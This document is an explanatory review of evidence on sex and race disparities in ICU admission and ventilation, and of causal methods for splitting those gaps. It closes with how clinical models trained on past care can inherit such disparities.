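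Experiments that use written cases cannot show that a bias is unconscious. FitzGerald and Hurst call this approach the assumption method because researchers assume that most doctors intend to ignore race and sex, and so attribute any difference in treatment partly to implicit processes. A difference may also be medically appropriate. If a man and a woman have the same creatinine level, for example, the woman's kidneys are probably working less well, which could be a reason to treat her differently.

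### Written cases about women and men

Larsson, Zettersten and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of gender on ICU admittance*, surveyed doctors at 15 Swedish hospitals, and 1,426 (about 30%) responded. Each read eight cases and decided whether the patient needed intensive care. The researchers had based the cases on real patients but altered them so that doctors would disagree. They prepared two versions of the survey with the patients' sexes swapped, and gave one to doctors born on odd dates and the other to those born on even dates. The doctors did not know this beforehand.

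| Case | Would admit, female patient | Would admit, male patient | Would admit, anesthesia and intensive care doctors | Would admit, other doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9% | 39.0% | 53.0% | 35.5% |
| 2 | 37.9% | 38.3% | 50.6% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 40.4% | 43.9% | 44.5% | 41.5% |
| 4 | 70.7% | 68.1% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 5 | 63.0% | 62.0% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| 6 | 66.9% | 69.8% | 67.3% | 68.6% |
| 7 | 48.9% | 53.3% | 65.5% | 46.9% |
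| 8 | 65.6% | 63.6% | 80.0% | 60.0% |

Across the eight cases, doctors would have admitted an average of 54.2% of the women and 54.8% of the men. They favored the woman in four cases and the man in four, and chance could explain each difference. A rough calculation that treats all the answers as independent suggests that an average gap of more than about three percentage points is unlikely. The doctors' specialty mattered much more than the patient's sex, and anesthesia and intensive care doctors were up to 20 percentage points more willing to admit.

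The same group then ran an international survey using only the most contentious of the eight Swedish cases (Zettersten, Jäderling and colleagues, 2019, *The impact of patient sex on intensive care unit admission*). They advertised it through the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, and 1,004 people in 75 countries responded. Software randomly named the patient John or Jane for each respondent. Among those who saw the name John, 70.1% would have admitted the patient, compared with 68.3% of those who saw Jane.

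Jane's odds ratio for admission was 0.9, with an interval from 0.7 to 1.2. If doctors admit 70% of men, that interval corresponds to admitting about 62% to 74% of women. The survey therefore cannot rule out a gap like the one in Taiwan, where women's adjusted odds ratio for intensive care was 0.77. The 2015 survey is stronger evidence against a gap of that size, which would have left women six or seven percentage points behind men in its cases.

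Both surveys depended on volunteers, and doctors who volunteer may be less biased than those who don't. The link to the 2019 survey was also open to anyone, so people outside medicine could have answered, and respondents could have answered more than once.

A larger survey is under way. Karolinska Institute's *Ethnic and Gender Based Admittance Patterns in the ICU* describes a plan to recruit 5,000 intensive care doctors in many countries. They will read eight cases in which the patient's sex is varied at random, and in one case the patient will have a name unusual for the country. A countdown timer will simulate some of the pressure they face at work. According to the plan, it is lucky that the 2019 survey is not widely cited, presumably because doctors who knew of it might guess the purpose of the new one. Syfrah (2022), a website that tracks clinical trials, lists November 2026 as the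 expected completion date. The researchers do not appear to have published any results yet.

### The Lisbon experiment

Madeira, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *The role of clinical and social criteria in intensive care unit admission*, found a preference for men. They asked each of nine ICU physicians to fill 24 beds from a list of 48 fictional patients, which produced 432 decisions. Each profile listed six clinical facts, including age, chronic illnesses and the severity of respiratory failure. Some profiles also included a blurred photograph of a Black or White man or woman.

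The physicians relied mainly on the clinical facts. They accepted 67.4% of the patients with the highest clinical score and 13.5% of those with the lowest. But they accepted men more often than women (57% versus 32%) and Black candidates more often than White candidates (51% versus 32%). Madeira and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have overcorrected, favoring some less qualified Black candidates to avoid appearing biased.

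The gap between men and women is far larger than anything in the two surveys, and nine physicians are too few to establish it. Madeira and colleagues argue that 432 decisions give the study enough statistical power, but those decisions are mostly evidence about nine particular people. The statistical model accounted for some physicians accepting more patients than others, but not for differences in how strongly they preferred men. A few physicians with a strong preference could therefore have produced much of the gap. The decisions also depended on each other, because with only 24 beds, accepting one patient meant rejecting another.

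The photographs cause a similar problem because there were only 16 faces, four for each combination of race and sex. If one of the Black men looked especially ill, even in a blurred picture, the analysis would count the physicians' reaction to him as a reaction to his race. The paper also does not make clear whether all nine physicians saw the same face with the same profile. If they did, the men may simply have had more persuasive profiles.

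The evidence for overcorrection is weaker still. When the researchers analyzed wrongly accepted candidates separately, neither sex nor race had a clear effect. They interpret an interaction between sex and race, which just missed statistical significance, as a sign of leniency toward Black men. But in the published results, that interaction comes from comparing White faces with profiles that had no picture. The comparison between White and Black faces was far from significant.

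The paper presents the experiment as a test of decisions under pressure, but the physicians had no time limit. They also did not take an implicit association test. They saw dozens of pictures of Black and White faces, so they may well have guessed that the study was about race. That could explain why they favored Black candidates, but physicians who wanted to look fair would presumably have tried not to favor men either. The preference for men is worth testing again with more physicians and more faces.

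### A simulation with Black and White actors

Meidert, Dönnges and colleagues (2023), in *Unconscious Bias among Health Professionals*, reviewed 81 studies, including a 2011 US experiment that used actors instead of written cases. Each of 33 hospital physicians treated a Black and a White actor playing patients with end-stage cancer and dangerously low blood oxygen. In the 32 pairs of encounters compared, the physicians intubated five Black and four White patients and admitted 14 Black and 12 White patients to intensive care. They asked about the patient's wishes regarding intubation in 28 of 32 encounters with each group.

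On average, the physicians estimated that 43% of Black patients and 34% of White patients like these would want a ventilator for one more week of life. They may not have acted on this belief because they usually asked the patient directly.

With so few patients, the experiment could have detected only a very large bias. By a rough calculation, it could have missed a difference in intubation rates of 15 percentage points in either direction. The gap between Black and White patients in the large US cohort study was about two intubations per 100 patients, and an experiment would need more than 3,000 patients in each group to detect a difference that small reliably. The result also may not apply beyond dying cancer patients, since doctors may think differently about a patient with pneumonia who could recover fully.

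### Why experiments and hospital records can disagree

A mild bias will not change a doctor's answer if the right decision is obvious. *The ICUPASS Study* (Chacko, Kanna and Devasar, 2026) surveyed British ICU staff about ten cases and found that their answers varied most when the case was ambiguous. Doctors were divided on all eight Swedish cases, so those cases were ambiguous enough to reveal a bias. Doctors in the 2019 survey each saw only one patient, so they could not easily have guessed the survey's purpose.

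A more important limitation of written cases is that they give every doctor the same facts. In a hospital, someone has to notice that the patient is getting worse, ask the right questions and order tests. FitzGerald and Hurst describe an experiment in which 256 British and US primary care doctors assessed patients with signs of heart disease. The doctors asked middle-aged women the fewest questions and prescribed them the least heart medication. Larsson and colleagues cite an examination in which 239 Swedish medical interns ordered laboratory tests more often for a man with neck pain than for a woman with the same complaint.

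If something similar happens on hospital wards, a woman's chart may contain less evidence of serious illness by the time an intensivist sees it. Even an unbiased intensivist would then turn women down more often. The 2015 survey included many ward doctors, so it tested whether they would recommend intensive care equally often for women and men with the same findings, but it could not test whether they would have gathered those findings equally well.

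Written cases also leave little room for a doctor's impression of the patient. In *U.K. Intensivists' Preferences for Patient Admission to ICU*, Bassford, Krucien and colleagues (2019) asked 303 senior intensive care doctors to choose between pairs of fictional patients. A junior colleague's view of how ill the patient looked influenced them more than the physiological measurements did. The experiment did not vary sex or race, but bias could easily enter a decision through such impressions.

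Small biases can also add up. Suppose a nurse, a ward doctor and an intensivist must each decide that a patient needs more care, and each is 3% less likely to do so for a woman. A woman would be about 9% less likely than a man to reach the ICU, but a survey would probably not detect the bias at any single step.

The two surveys also asked only about admission, not about hurried bedside decisions such as intubation. Meidert and colleagues include an experiment in which 99 US physicians' prescriptions varied with the patient's race, the physician's gender and how much else the physician had to think about.

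Doctors may not be biased when they decide whom to admit. Some hospital records are consistent with this for race. *Characterizing equity of intensive care unit admissions* found that among US patients with acute respiratory failure, Asian or Pacific Islander patients were more likely than White patients to enter intensive care, after adjustment (odds ratio 1.26). For sex, the 2015 survey makes it unlikely that doctors are generally reluctant to admit women, at least among doctors like those who answered. Bias could still affect how doctors investigate women's illnesses or when they intubate them.

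### Whether implicit test scores predict treatment

Two reviews published in 2017 reached opposite conclusions about implicit bias and care. FitzGerald and Hurst report that every study in their review that looked for a correlation found that health workers with more implicit bias provided lower-quality care. *A Systematic Review of the Impact of Physician Implicit Racial Bias* (Dehon, Weiss and colleagues, 2017) found that many physicians had an implicit preference for White people, but that this did not seem to affect their clinical decisions. Two studies had reported an effect, but their evidence was low-quality. The review covered nine studies, according to a summary by AHRQ, the US government's health research agency.

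The reviews probably differ partly because Dehon and colleagues looked only at racial bias and clinical decisions, while FitzGerald and Hurst included other biases and a wider range of outcomes.

Meidert and colleagues compared 20 later studies that used both an implicit association test and written cases. Thirteen found bias in both, and seven found it only in the test. These results don't show that the scores predict treatment, because a group of doctors could, on average, have pro-White scores and treat White patients better even if the doctors with the highest scores treated patients no differently from those with the lowest. Testing for a link requires comparing individual doctors, as one study in the review did with US clinicians treating high blood pressure. Black patients gave lower ratings to clinicians with more implicit bias, but treatment did not differ by race, whatever the clinician's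 score.

Gonzalez and colleagues had the New York physicians examine an actor playing a patient with signs of a heart attack, and the actor then rated their communication on a five-point scale. White actors' ratings rose by about 1.3 points for each additional point in the physician's pro-White bias score. Gonzalez and colleagues describe Black actors' ratings as more negative, but their figures show that these ratings barely changed with the physician's score. At a typical bias score of 0.4, Black actors' predicted ratings were higher than White actors'. Only three Black and six White actors took part, so the results may also reflect how strictly each actor rated people.

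The evidence therefore supports implicit bias better as an explanation for poor communication than for unequal treatment. Reducing unequal treatment may not require changing anyone's unconscious associations. Meidert and colleagues describe an experiment in which some physicians could exchange information with colleagues while working on a case. These physicians' recommendations became more accurate and showed no bias, while the control group's still differed by the patient's race and sex.

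### The doctor's gender

Male and female doctors gave similar answers in the surveys. In 2019, 70.1% of male doctors and 69.7% of female doctors would have admitted the patient. In 2015, female doctors were clearly more willing to admit in three of the eight cases, and male doctors in one.

Records from an Israeli hospital with few ICU beds show a larger difference. *The association between the patient and the physician genders* (Sagy, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) examined 831 patients treated in the hospital's emergency resuscitation room in 2011 and 2012. The table gives adjusted odds ratios for ICU admission, relative to male patients with male physicians.

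| Patient | Male physician | Female physician |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 | 0.43 (0.21–0.89) |
| Woman | 0.53 (0.32–0.86) | 0.21 (0.09–0.51) |

Female physicians were less likely than male physicians to admit patients of either sex, and the women they treated had the lowest odds of admission. The relative gap between women and men was nearly the same for both groups of physicians. Women's odds were 0.53 times men's under male physicians and 0.49 times men's (0.21 divided by 0.43) under female physicians. The results therefore don't show that female physicians were especially reluctant to admit women.

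The study did not assign patients to physicians at random, so the patients whom female physicians treated, only 188 in all, may have been less ill than those whom male physicians treated. Sagy and colleagues adjusted for age, diabetes, how the patient arrived, blood acidity and whether the patient had needed a breathing tube and blood pressure drugs. They did not adjust for diagnosis or the physician's experience, either of which could affect who gets a bed.

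### What patients and families want

Refusals by patients or their families could also lower a group's admission rate. In a Swiss survey of intensive care doctors (*National questionnaire survey on what influences doctors' decisions about admission*), 71% rated patients' wishes as important or very important, compared with 2% for social and economic circumstances. In the British choice experiment, the family's views had more influence than any other factor except age. Patients were six times less likely to be admitted if the family opposed it.

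The Swiss and Swedish registries suggest that when staff limited treatment, they cited the patient's own wishes slightly more often for women than for men.

Recordings of family meetings suggest that families' refusals do not explain why Black patients receive less ventilation. *Racial Differences in Shared Decision-Making About Critical Illness* (Ashana, Welsh and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 39 conversations between clinicians and relatives making decisions for patients on ventilators. Many of the White relatives preferred comfort care or a limited trial of treatment, while none of the Black relatives explicitly did. But the sample was small and left out families who had refused a ventilator from the start.

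Asking patients what treatment they want is more reliable than assuming. In the 2011 experiment with actors, the physicians greatly overestimated how many patients of both races wanted intensive treatment near the end of life.

### How clinicians talk with Black and White families

Ashana and colleagues used recordings from a trial at 13 US ICUs between 2012 and 2017. They chose 20 meetings with Black relatives and 19 with White relatives who were similar in age, sex and health literacy. The analysts did not know the relatives' race when they labeled what each person said, but they knew it when they compared the groups.

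The meetings were about equally long, but Ashana and colleagues found that clinicians gave Black relatives less emotional support and less medical information, often failed to respond when they expressed trust or thanks, and more often challenged their wish to continue treatment. One clinician told a Black woman who understood complex treatments that the patient's kidneys, lungs and brain were "unhappy." Another repeatedly interrupted a Black nurse who was asking about antibiotics. By contrast, clinicians gave a White ICU nurse long explanations and asked her open questions about what she had noticed.

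The relatives' different preferences explain part of the resistance, because clinicians supported comfort care more readily with both groups. But Black relatives who wanted to continue treatment met more resistance than White relatives who wanted the same. In two meetings, clinicians questioned further treatment for Black patients who later left the hospital alive.

Ashana and colleagues described patterns in the conversations but didn't measure their size, so we can't tell how much more often clinicians challenged Black relatives. No one among the clinicians or on the analysis team was Black. The clinicians knew they were being recorded, which probably made them more careful and may have hidden some of the difference.

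*Perspectives of Black and White Family Members on Medical Decision Making* (Ray, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 Black and 18 White relatives of ventilated patients in one health system in the southeastern United States. Some Black relatives felt pressure to accept the team's recommendation quickly, including advice to stop ventilation. Some held back questions because they feared that staff would take offense and give the patient worse care. They often trusted the clinicians' skill but not their intentions.

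Yet the median rating of the ICU doctor's communication was 10 out of 10 in both groups. Either most families were satisfied and the interviews brought out the exceptions, or some relatives were reluctant to give a low score. Only 43 of the 82 people approached completed an interview, and those with strong feelings may have been more likely to take part.

Poor communication could lead relatives who feel pressured to agree to stop a ventilator that the patient would have wanted, while relatives who distrust the staff may insist on continuing one that no longer helps. The Black and White patients discussed in the recorded meetings had similar treatment and survival. Thirteen of the 20 Black patients and 11 of the 19 White patients had a tracheostomy for long-term ventilation, and 15 patients in each group left the hospital alive.

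## Causal analyses that split a treatment gap into its parts

Experiments can isolate a doctor's response to sex or race, but only with written cases or actors. Other researchers have tried to split the treatment gaps in hospital records into parts, separating the share due to illness or age from the rest. To do this, they must estimate things that never happened, such as how often doctors would have ventilated the same women had they been men. These estimates depend on assumptions that the researchers cannot confirm from the records.

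### The causal diagram

These analyses start from a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one factor to another means that the first affects the second. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) uses a diagram with five kinds of factor:

- the patient's group, such as sex or race;
- confounders, such as age, which differ between the groups although group membership does not change them;
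- mediators, such as severity of illness, which group membership may change;
- the decision, such as whether to ventilate;
- the outcome, such as survival.

The group and the confounders can each affect the mediators, the decision and the outcome. The mediators affect the decision and the outcome, and the decision affects the outcome.

A gap in ventilation between men and women then has three parts. The direct effect is how much more often doctors would ventilate the women if they treated them as men while each woman's illness stayed the same. The indirect effect is the further increase if the women also had the illnesses they would have had as men. Whatever remains is the spurious effect, which comes from confounders such as age. In symbols, let V(a, b) be the women's ventilation rate if their sex were a for the decision itself and b for its influence on their illness:

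- direct effect = V(male, female) − V(female, female);
- indirect effect = V(male, male) − V(male, female);
- spurious effect = the men's actual rate − V(male, male).

Suppose 20% of the women in a unit and 30% of the men are severely ill, and the two groups have the same age distribution. Doctors ventilate 40% of the severely ill women and 5% of the other women, or 12% of all women. For men the rates are 50% and 10%, or 22% of all men. If doctors applied the men's rates to the women, they would ventilate 18% of them. Six points of the ten-point gap are therefore direct, and the other four are indirect because they come from the difference in severity.

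The split depends on which group the calculation starts from. If doctors instead applied the women's rates to the men, they would ventilate 15.5% of the men, so the direct effect would be 6.5 percentage points and the indirect effect 3.5.

### Ventilation of women and men in Boston

Plečko and Bareinboim applied this method to 50,827 ICU patients in MIMIC-IV, excluding anyone ventilated immediately on arrival. Doctors ventilated 5,404 of these patients (10.6%) within 48 hours. They treated age as the only confounder, and the SOFA score, breathing rate and pressure of oxygen in the blood as mediators.

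Doctors ventilated men 2.2 percentage points more often than women. Of that gap, 1.6 points were direct, 0.3 indirect and 0.3 spurious, so recorded severity and age explained only about a quarter of it. If half of the patients were women, the gap would mean that doctors ventilated about 11.7% of men and 9.5% of women, an odds ratio of roughly 0.79 for women. Modra and colleagues found a similar odds ratio, 0.83, when they pooled 21 studies.

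The direct effect includes every influence of sex that does not pass through the three mediators, so it is not a measure of discrimination. For example, women more often have treatment limitations, and any ventilation they forgo for that reason counts toward the direct effect. So does any effect of differences in diagnosis between women and men. In practice, the direct effect is close to the adjusted gap reported in a cohort study. The analysis adds an estimate of how much severity and age contribute to the gap, but the causes of the largest part remain unknown.

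Plečko and Bareinboim also asked whether doctors ventilated women less because fewer women would have benefited. Their outcome measure was average oxygen saturation in the three hours after ventilation began or, for patients who were never ventilated, in the three hours after their twelfth hour in the unit. A saturation of 97% or more scores 0. Below that, the score is minus the square of the shortfall in percentage points, so 95% scores −4 and 88% scores −81.

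A machine-learning model then predicted each patient's score with and without a ventilator, and the difference was the patient's estimated benefit. Plečko and Bareinboim sorted patients into ten groups by estimated benefit and found that doctors ventilated women less often than men in every group. If the estimates are right, differences in benefit cannot explain the whole gap.

But oxygen saturation over three hours may be a poor proxy for survival. Doctors usually give a high concentration of oxygen around the time they intubate, so saturation can rise even in a patient who will die despite ventilation. The score also omits other reasons for intubation, so a model trained on it would estimate little benefit from intubating a comatose patient with normal oxygen levels.

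### Policies that treat those who benefit most

Plečko and Bareinboim call a policy benefit-fair if women and men with the same expected benefit have the same chance of treatment. For every level of benefit b:

P(treated | benefit = b, female) = P(treated | benefit = b, male)

If there are enough ventilators, Plečko and Bareinboim's policy treats everyone who is likely to benefit. If not, it ranks patients by benefit and treats them from the top until the ventilators run out, drawing lots at the cut-off with the same odds for women and men. With 5,404 ventilators for the Boston patients, this means treating the top 10% and six in ten of the next 1%. They prove that no other policy with the same number of ventilators achieves a better expected outcome, provided the benefit estimates are correct.

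They also tested a version that removes the direct effect of sex on benefit. The model had predicted a slightly larger benefit for men than for women with the same age and measurements, so this version gives every woman the benefit score the model would give a man with her age and measurements. The table shows how much more often men would be ventilated than women under each policy, in percentage points.

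| Policy | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Highest benefit first | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Highest benefit first, without the direct effect of sex on benefit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Ranking by benefit nearly eliminates the direct effect but doubles the indirect one. The men were sicker on average, and the policy seems to follow recorded severity more closely than the doctors did. If half of the patients were women, the policy would move about 165 of the 5,404 ventilations from men to women, and the second version would move about 25 more. Either version could affect many more patients, because it might also change which women and which men are ventilated.

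Whether the second version is fairer depends on why women's estimated benefit is lower. If women's bodies respond less to ventilation, the policy gives some ventilators to women who will gain less than the men who miss out. But women might also gain less because of how staff treat them on the ventilator, for instance by giving them breaths that are too large for their lungs. Ranking patients by unadjusted benefit would then make women less likely to get a ventilator because of the poor care they receive on it.

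Plečko and Bareinboim describe a sharper conflict, in which a hospital may have to choose between equal treatment for patients who would benefit equally and equal treatment rates for men and women. Their example is an invented cancer clinic that can operate on only half of its patients. Screening catches women's cancers earlier, so women gain less from surgery on average, and a policy that treats patients with the same expected benefit alike operates on women 50 percentage points less often than on men. If a regulator allowed a gap of only 20 points, the clinic would operate on women whose chance of a good outcome rises by as little as 12 points and turn away men whose chance would rise by 20.

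### Who reaches the ICU

*An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) splits a gap in deaths, rather than treatment, into its parts. It compares Indigenous and non-Indigenous patients among 1,035,890 people admitted to Australian ICUs between 2018 and 2024, and Black and White patients among 38,844 in MIMIC-IV, a Boston dataset. In Australia, 7.9% of Indigenous and 7.5% of non-Indigenous patients died in hospital. In Boston, 6.9% of Black and 7.7% of White patients died.

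The overall gaps point in opposite directions, but their corresponding parts point in the same direction. The table gives the minority group's mortality minus the majority's, in percentage points.

| Part of the gap | Indigenous patients, Australia | Black patients, Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious (age, sex and, in Australia, the wealth of the patient's area) | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Indirect (chronic illness, diagnosis, urgency and severity) | +2.7 | +1.3 |
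| Direct | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Total | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The spurious effect comes mainly from age. Indigenous patients were on average 13.6 years younger than other Australian patients, and Black patients in Boston were 6.3 years younger than White patients. Being younger lowers their mortality, but Plečko and colleagues think these patients need intensive care earlier in life because they have more chronic illness or less access to primary care.

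The indirect effect raises mortality because minority patients had worse chronic health and came to the ICU more often in an emergency and less often after planned surgery.

The direct effect is harder to explain. Minority patients were less likely to die than majority patients with the same recorded characteristics, mostly among those admitted for medical rather than surgical reasons. Plečko and colleagues doubt that biology is the cause, because a biological advantage would probably also protect surgical patients, and the two minority groups have very different ancestry. Poverty is also unlikely to explain it, since poverty normally raises the risk of death.

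They suggest that the effect arises from who reaches the ICU. Suppose 100 people in each of two equally large groups get a severe infection, and 20 in each group die in intensive care. In the minority group, another 100 people enter the ICU with complications of diabetes that a family doctor could have prevented, and five of them die. More people in the minority group died, but its ICU mortality is 12.5%, compared with 20% in the majority group, because poor primary care added patients who were less likely to die.

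Adjusting for diagnosis and severity should remove this effect if the records describe both completely. The explanation therefore holds only if the extra patients were less ill than they appear in their records.

To test the idea, Plečko and colleagues compared Australian ICU admissions with census figures. After adjustment for age, Indigenous people were 182% more likely than other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason, 79% more likely to enter after emergency surgery, and 14% less likely to enter after planned surgery. The direct survival advantage tended to be larger in the age and admission groups where Indigenous people's excess risk of admission was higher (correlation 0.45, interval 0.22 to 0.68). In both countries, minority patients who survived were also more likely to return to the ICU.

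This fits the primary care explanation but doesn't establish it. The correlation is based on only 12 groups, so a general difference between medical and surgical patients could produce much of it. The study also had no data on how common each disease was, and Indigenous Australians might enter intensive care more often because more of them are seriously ill. Remote hospitals might also send patients with milder illness to the ICU because they have nowhere else to monitor them. Plečko and colleagues have built a map that tracks the excess risk by area. In one outback region, it reaches ten times the risk of other Australians. They regard a high excess as a possible sign of poor access to primary care, and the map could help researchers check this.

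The way patients reach the ICU also matters for gaps in ventilation. Before any adjustment, doctors in the Boston data ventilated 31.9% of Black patients and 40.0% of White patients. In Australia, they ventilated 39.1% of Indigenous patients and 30.7% of other patients. If Black patients in Boston were less ill than their records suggest, doctors may have been right to ventilate them less often than White patients with the same scores. Oxygen sensors that read too high in dark skin have the opposite effect, making patients look less ill than they are.

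### How oxygen readings affect ventilation

*Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much the sensors matter by dividing the mediators into oxygen measurements (the finger sensor's reading, the arterial saturation and the difference between them) and the remaining laboratory results and vital signs. A path-specific effect is the part of a gap that runs through one set of mediators. For the oxygen measurements, this is the ventilation rate if all patients were Black, minus the rate if they were Black but had the oxygen measurements of White patients with the same other laboratory results and vital signs.

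The team analyzed 37,222 admissions in eICU and 4,897 in MIMIC-IV.

| Effect of being Black rather than White, through the oxygen measurements | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of invasive ventilation, percentage points | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Time on the ventilator, hours | +2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

On these figures, the oxygen measurements lead doctors to ventilate two to five fewer Black patients per 1,000. The cohort study by Abdelmalek and colleagues found a much larger gap of roughly 20 per 1,000, although the two studies selected different patients. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors deciding whether to intubate may rely on enough other information to make up for a misleading sensor.

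The effect on duration is larger, and in both databases it was pronounced among patients whose sensors read 90% to 95% when their true saturation was 10 to 20 points lower. Perhaps doctors recognize these patients' illness late, so the patients are sicker by the time they are intubated. But Zhang and colleagues also point to racial differences in end-of-life care, which could keep some Black patients on a ventilator longer for reasons unrelated to oxygen.

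The small effect on ventilation rates warrants caution, partly because the study included only patients with at least one arterial sample taken within five minutes of a sensor reading. Doctors tend to order this test when they are already worried, and the result shows them the sensor's error. Patients whose falsely normal readings reassured their doctors may never have had an arterial sample, so the study probably missed many of the people whom sensor errors harmed most.

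The chosen path also includes true oxygen levels, so the estimate does not isolate sensor error. If Black and White patients with similar laboratory results differ in lung function, that difference counts toward the effect even if the sensor is accurate.

Timing is another problem. The researchers averaged each patient's measurements up to the start of ventilation, or up to discharge for patients who were never ventilated, and gave the latest ones the most weight. For many unventilated patients, the average describes their condition when they had recovered and were about to leave, but doctors had to decide about ventilation earlier, when the patient was still ill.

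The published intervals also look too narrow. Time on a ventilator varies by days from patient to patient, so 4,897 admissions are unlikely to be enough to estimate the effect to within half an hour. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 random resamples of the data. Their intervals may show the uncertainty in the average of those runs rather than the variation among them, in which case the true uncertainty would be about 22 times as large.

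The study does show how much the choice of mediators matters. When the team left out the other laboratory results and vital signs, as some earlier research had done, the estimated effect of the oxygen measurements became larger and in some cases changed direction. The direct effect of race on ventilation rates was negative in eICU and positive in MIMIC-IV, so two researchers who each used only one of the databases could have reached opposite conclusions.

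### Whether treatment helps each group equally

Benefit fairness requires knowing how much each patient gains from treatment. In their sepsis study, Struja and colleagues found that ventilation, dialysis and blood pressure drugs each had similar effects on deaths in White patients and in the combined minority group. If benefits are distributed the same way in two groups, a benefit-fair policy treats both at the same rate. Similar average benefits are weaker evidence that the rates should match, because one group could still contain more patients who would gain a lot and more who would be harmed.

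The study imitates a randomized trial partly to prevent a common error. A patient who starts ventilation on the fifth day has already survived four days without it, so counting that patient as treated from the start would make ventilation look safer than it is. Struja and colleagues therefore counted patients as untreated if they started after the window, which was 24 hours for ventilation and three days for dialysis, just as a trial keeps patients in their assigned group.

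They then estimated the average treatment effect, which is the difference between the death rate if everyone received the treatment and the rate if no one did:

average effect = E[ E(Y | A = 1, W) − E(Y | A = 0, W) ]

Here Y is death, A is 1 for treated and 0 for untreated patients, and W stands for recorded factors such as age, chronic illness and severity. The inner terms are the predicted risks of death for a patient with given factors, and the outer one averages their difference over all patients. The researchers combined a model that predicted deaths with one that predicted who received treatment, so the estimate can still be correct if one of them is wrong.

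Doctors ventilated 43.3% of the combined minority group and 44.2% of White patients within the window, and gave dialysis to 11.2% and 6.1%, respectively. At least part of the dialysis gap probably reflects greater need among the minority patients, 19.2% of whom had moderate or severe chronic kidney disease, compared with 10.5% of White patients.

As a check, Struja and colleagues asked whether the treatments affected the chance of dying or leaving the hospital at an odd-numbered hour. They found no effect and took this as a sign that their adjustment had worked. But sicker patients are no more likely than others to die or leave at an odd-numbered hour, so this test would not have detected it if doctors had ventilated patients who were sicker than their records showed.

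The dialysis results suggest that something like this did happen. Among patients with the lowest predicted risk of death, dialysis appeared to raise mortality by 6 percentage points in White patients and 5 points in other patients. Dialysis may harm people who don't need it, but doctors rarely give it to patients who are only mildly ill, so the low-risk patients who received it may have been in more danger than their scores indicated.

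The design could also hide a benefit of ventilation. It excluded everyone who stayed less than a day, which removed early deaths that a ventilator might have prevented. It adjusted for measurements from the whole first day, including some taken after treatment had begun. If ventilation had already improved a patient's oxygen level, adjusting for that level would remove part of the effect. *A causal inference framework to compare the effectiveness of life-sustaining ICU therapies* (Matos, Struja and Woite, 2025) likewise found no average survival benefit in cancer patients with sepsis. Much of the same team used a similar approach, so the two studies may share these weaknesses.

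### Shared assumptions and race as a cause

All of these analyses assume that the records include every important factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Those that split a gap also assume that the arrows in the diagram are right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails if an unrecorded factor affects both the oxygen measurements and the other results. Poor circulation could do this, since it disturbs the finger sensor and raises lactate.

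The groups must also overlap, meaning that for each kind of patient in one group there are similar patients in the other. To test this, Plečko and colleagues left out the patients with the fewest counterparts in the other group, up to 5% of the total, and the results hardly changed.

These analyses also assume that it makes sense to ask what would happen if a patient belonged to another group. This kind of question is fairly clear when it concerns ventilation, because a doctor could have decided differently. It is disputed when it concerns race, because many statisticians hold that only something one could change, at least in principle, can count as a cause. No one can assign a patient a different race, and it is unclear what else would have to change with it. A Black patient who had been White from birth might have had different parents, schools, neighborhoods and doctors, and might never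 have become ill.

One answer is to study perceived race, as experiments with written cases do. The effect of a doctor's perception is well defined, but it leaves out the poverty or poor care that came before the doctor saw the patient. The direct effects estimated from hospital records combine the effect of perception with those of refusals, unrecorded illness and any biological differences. Sex raises a similar problem, since a change of sex could mean a different body, a different upbringing or just a different name on the chart.

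The dispute also affects how the gap is split. Plečko and colleagues treated the wealth of an Australian patient's area as a confounder, so its effect on deaths counts as spurious. If generations of discrimination made Indigenous Australians poorer, group membership affects health partly through poverty, and that effect belongs in the indirect part. The total gap in deaths would stay the same, but more of the harm would count as a consequence of being Indigenous.

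Researchers can avoid imagining a change of race by asking a narrower question, such as how many fewer Indigenous patients would die if their chronic health were as good as that of other patients the same age. Better primary care could in principle improve their health that much. The answer would still depend on whether the records include everything else that differs between the patients.

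## How a model trained on past care can learn a disparity

Causal analyses leave most of the ventilation gap between women and men unexplained, but a developer can train a model on records of past care without knowing why the gap exists. The model may keep, widen or remove the gap, depending on what the developer trains it to predict and how a hospital uses the predictions.

In a hypothetical hospital, 1,000 men and 1,000 women have equal need for ventilation and the same wishes about it. Doctors ventilate 600 of the men (60%) and 500 of the women (50%), so the whole ten-point gap is a disparity.

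### Copying clinicians

The simplest approach is imitation learning. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (Jeong, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) describes its basic form, behavioral cloning. The developer gives a model many examples of a patient's condition paired with the treatment doctors chose, then adjusts the model until it matches those choices as closely as possible, regardless of whether the patients survived.

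In the invented hospital, a model that receives each patient's sex would predict a 60% chance of ventilation for a man and 50% for a woman. An accuracy test would not reveal a problem, because it would compare the model's predictions with the same doctors' decisions.

A model that copies past care can also help researchers look for disparities. Jeong and colleagues propose training a model on the sepsis care of one group and applying it to the charts of another, using MIMIC-IV and records from 12 New England hospitals. If a model trained on men's charts recommends more treatment for women than they received, doctors treated men and women with similar charts differently. An unrecorded difference in illness could explain this, as in any adjusted comparison.

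### Proxies for sex and race

If the developer removes sex from the data and nothing else reveals it, the model predicts 55% for everyone and the gap disappears. But other variables usually reveal sex at least partly. Suppose 80% of the men and 20% of the women are taller than 168 cm, and the doctors responded to sex, not height. They ventilated 580 of the 1,000 tall patients and 520 of the 1,000 short ones, so a model given height predicts 58% for tall patients and 52% for short ones. The average prediction is then 56.8% for men and 53.2% for women, so more than a third of the gap remains.

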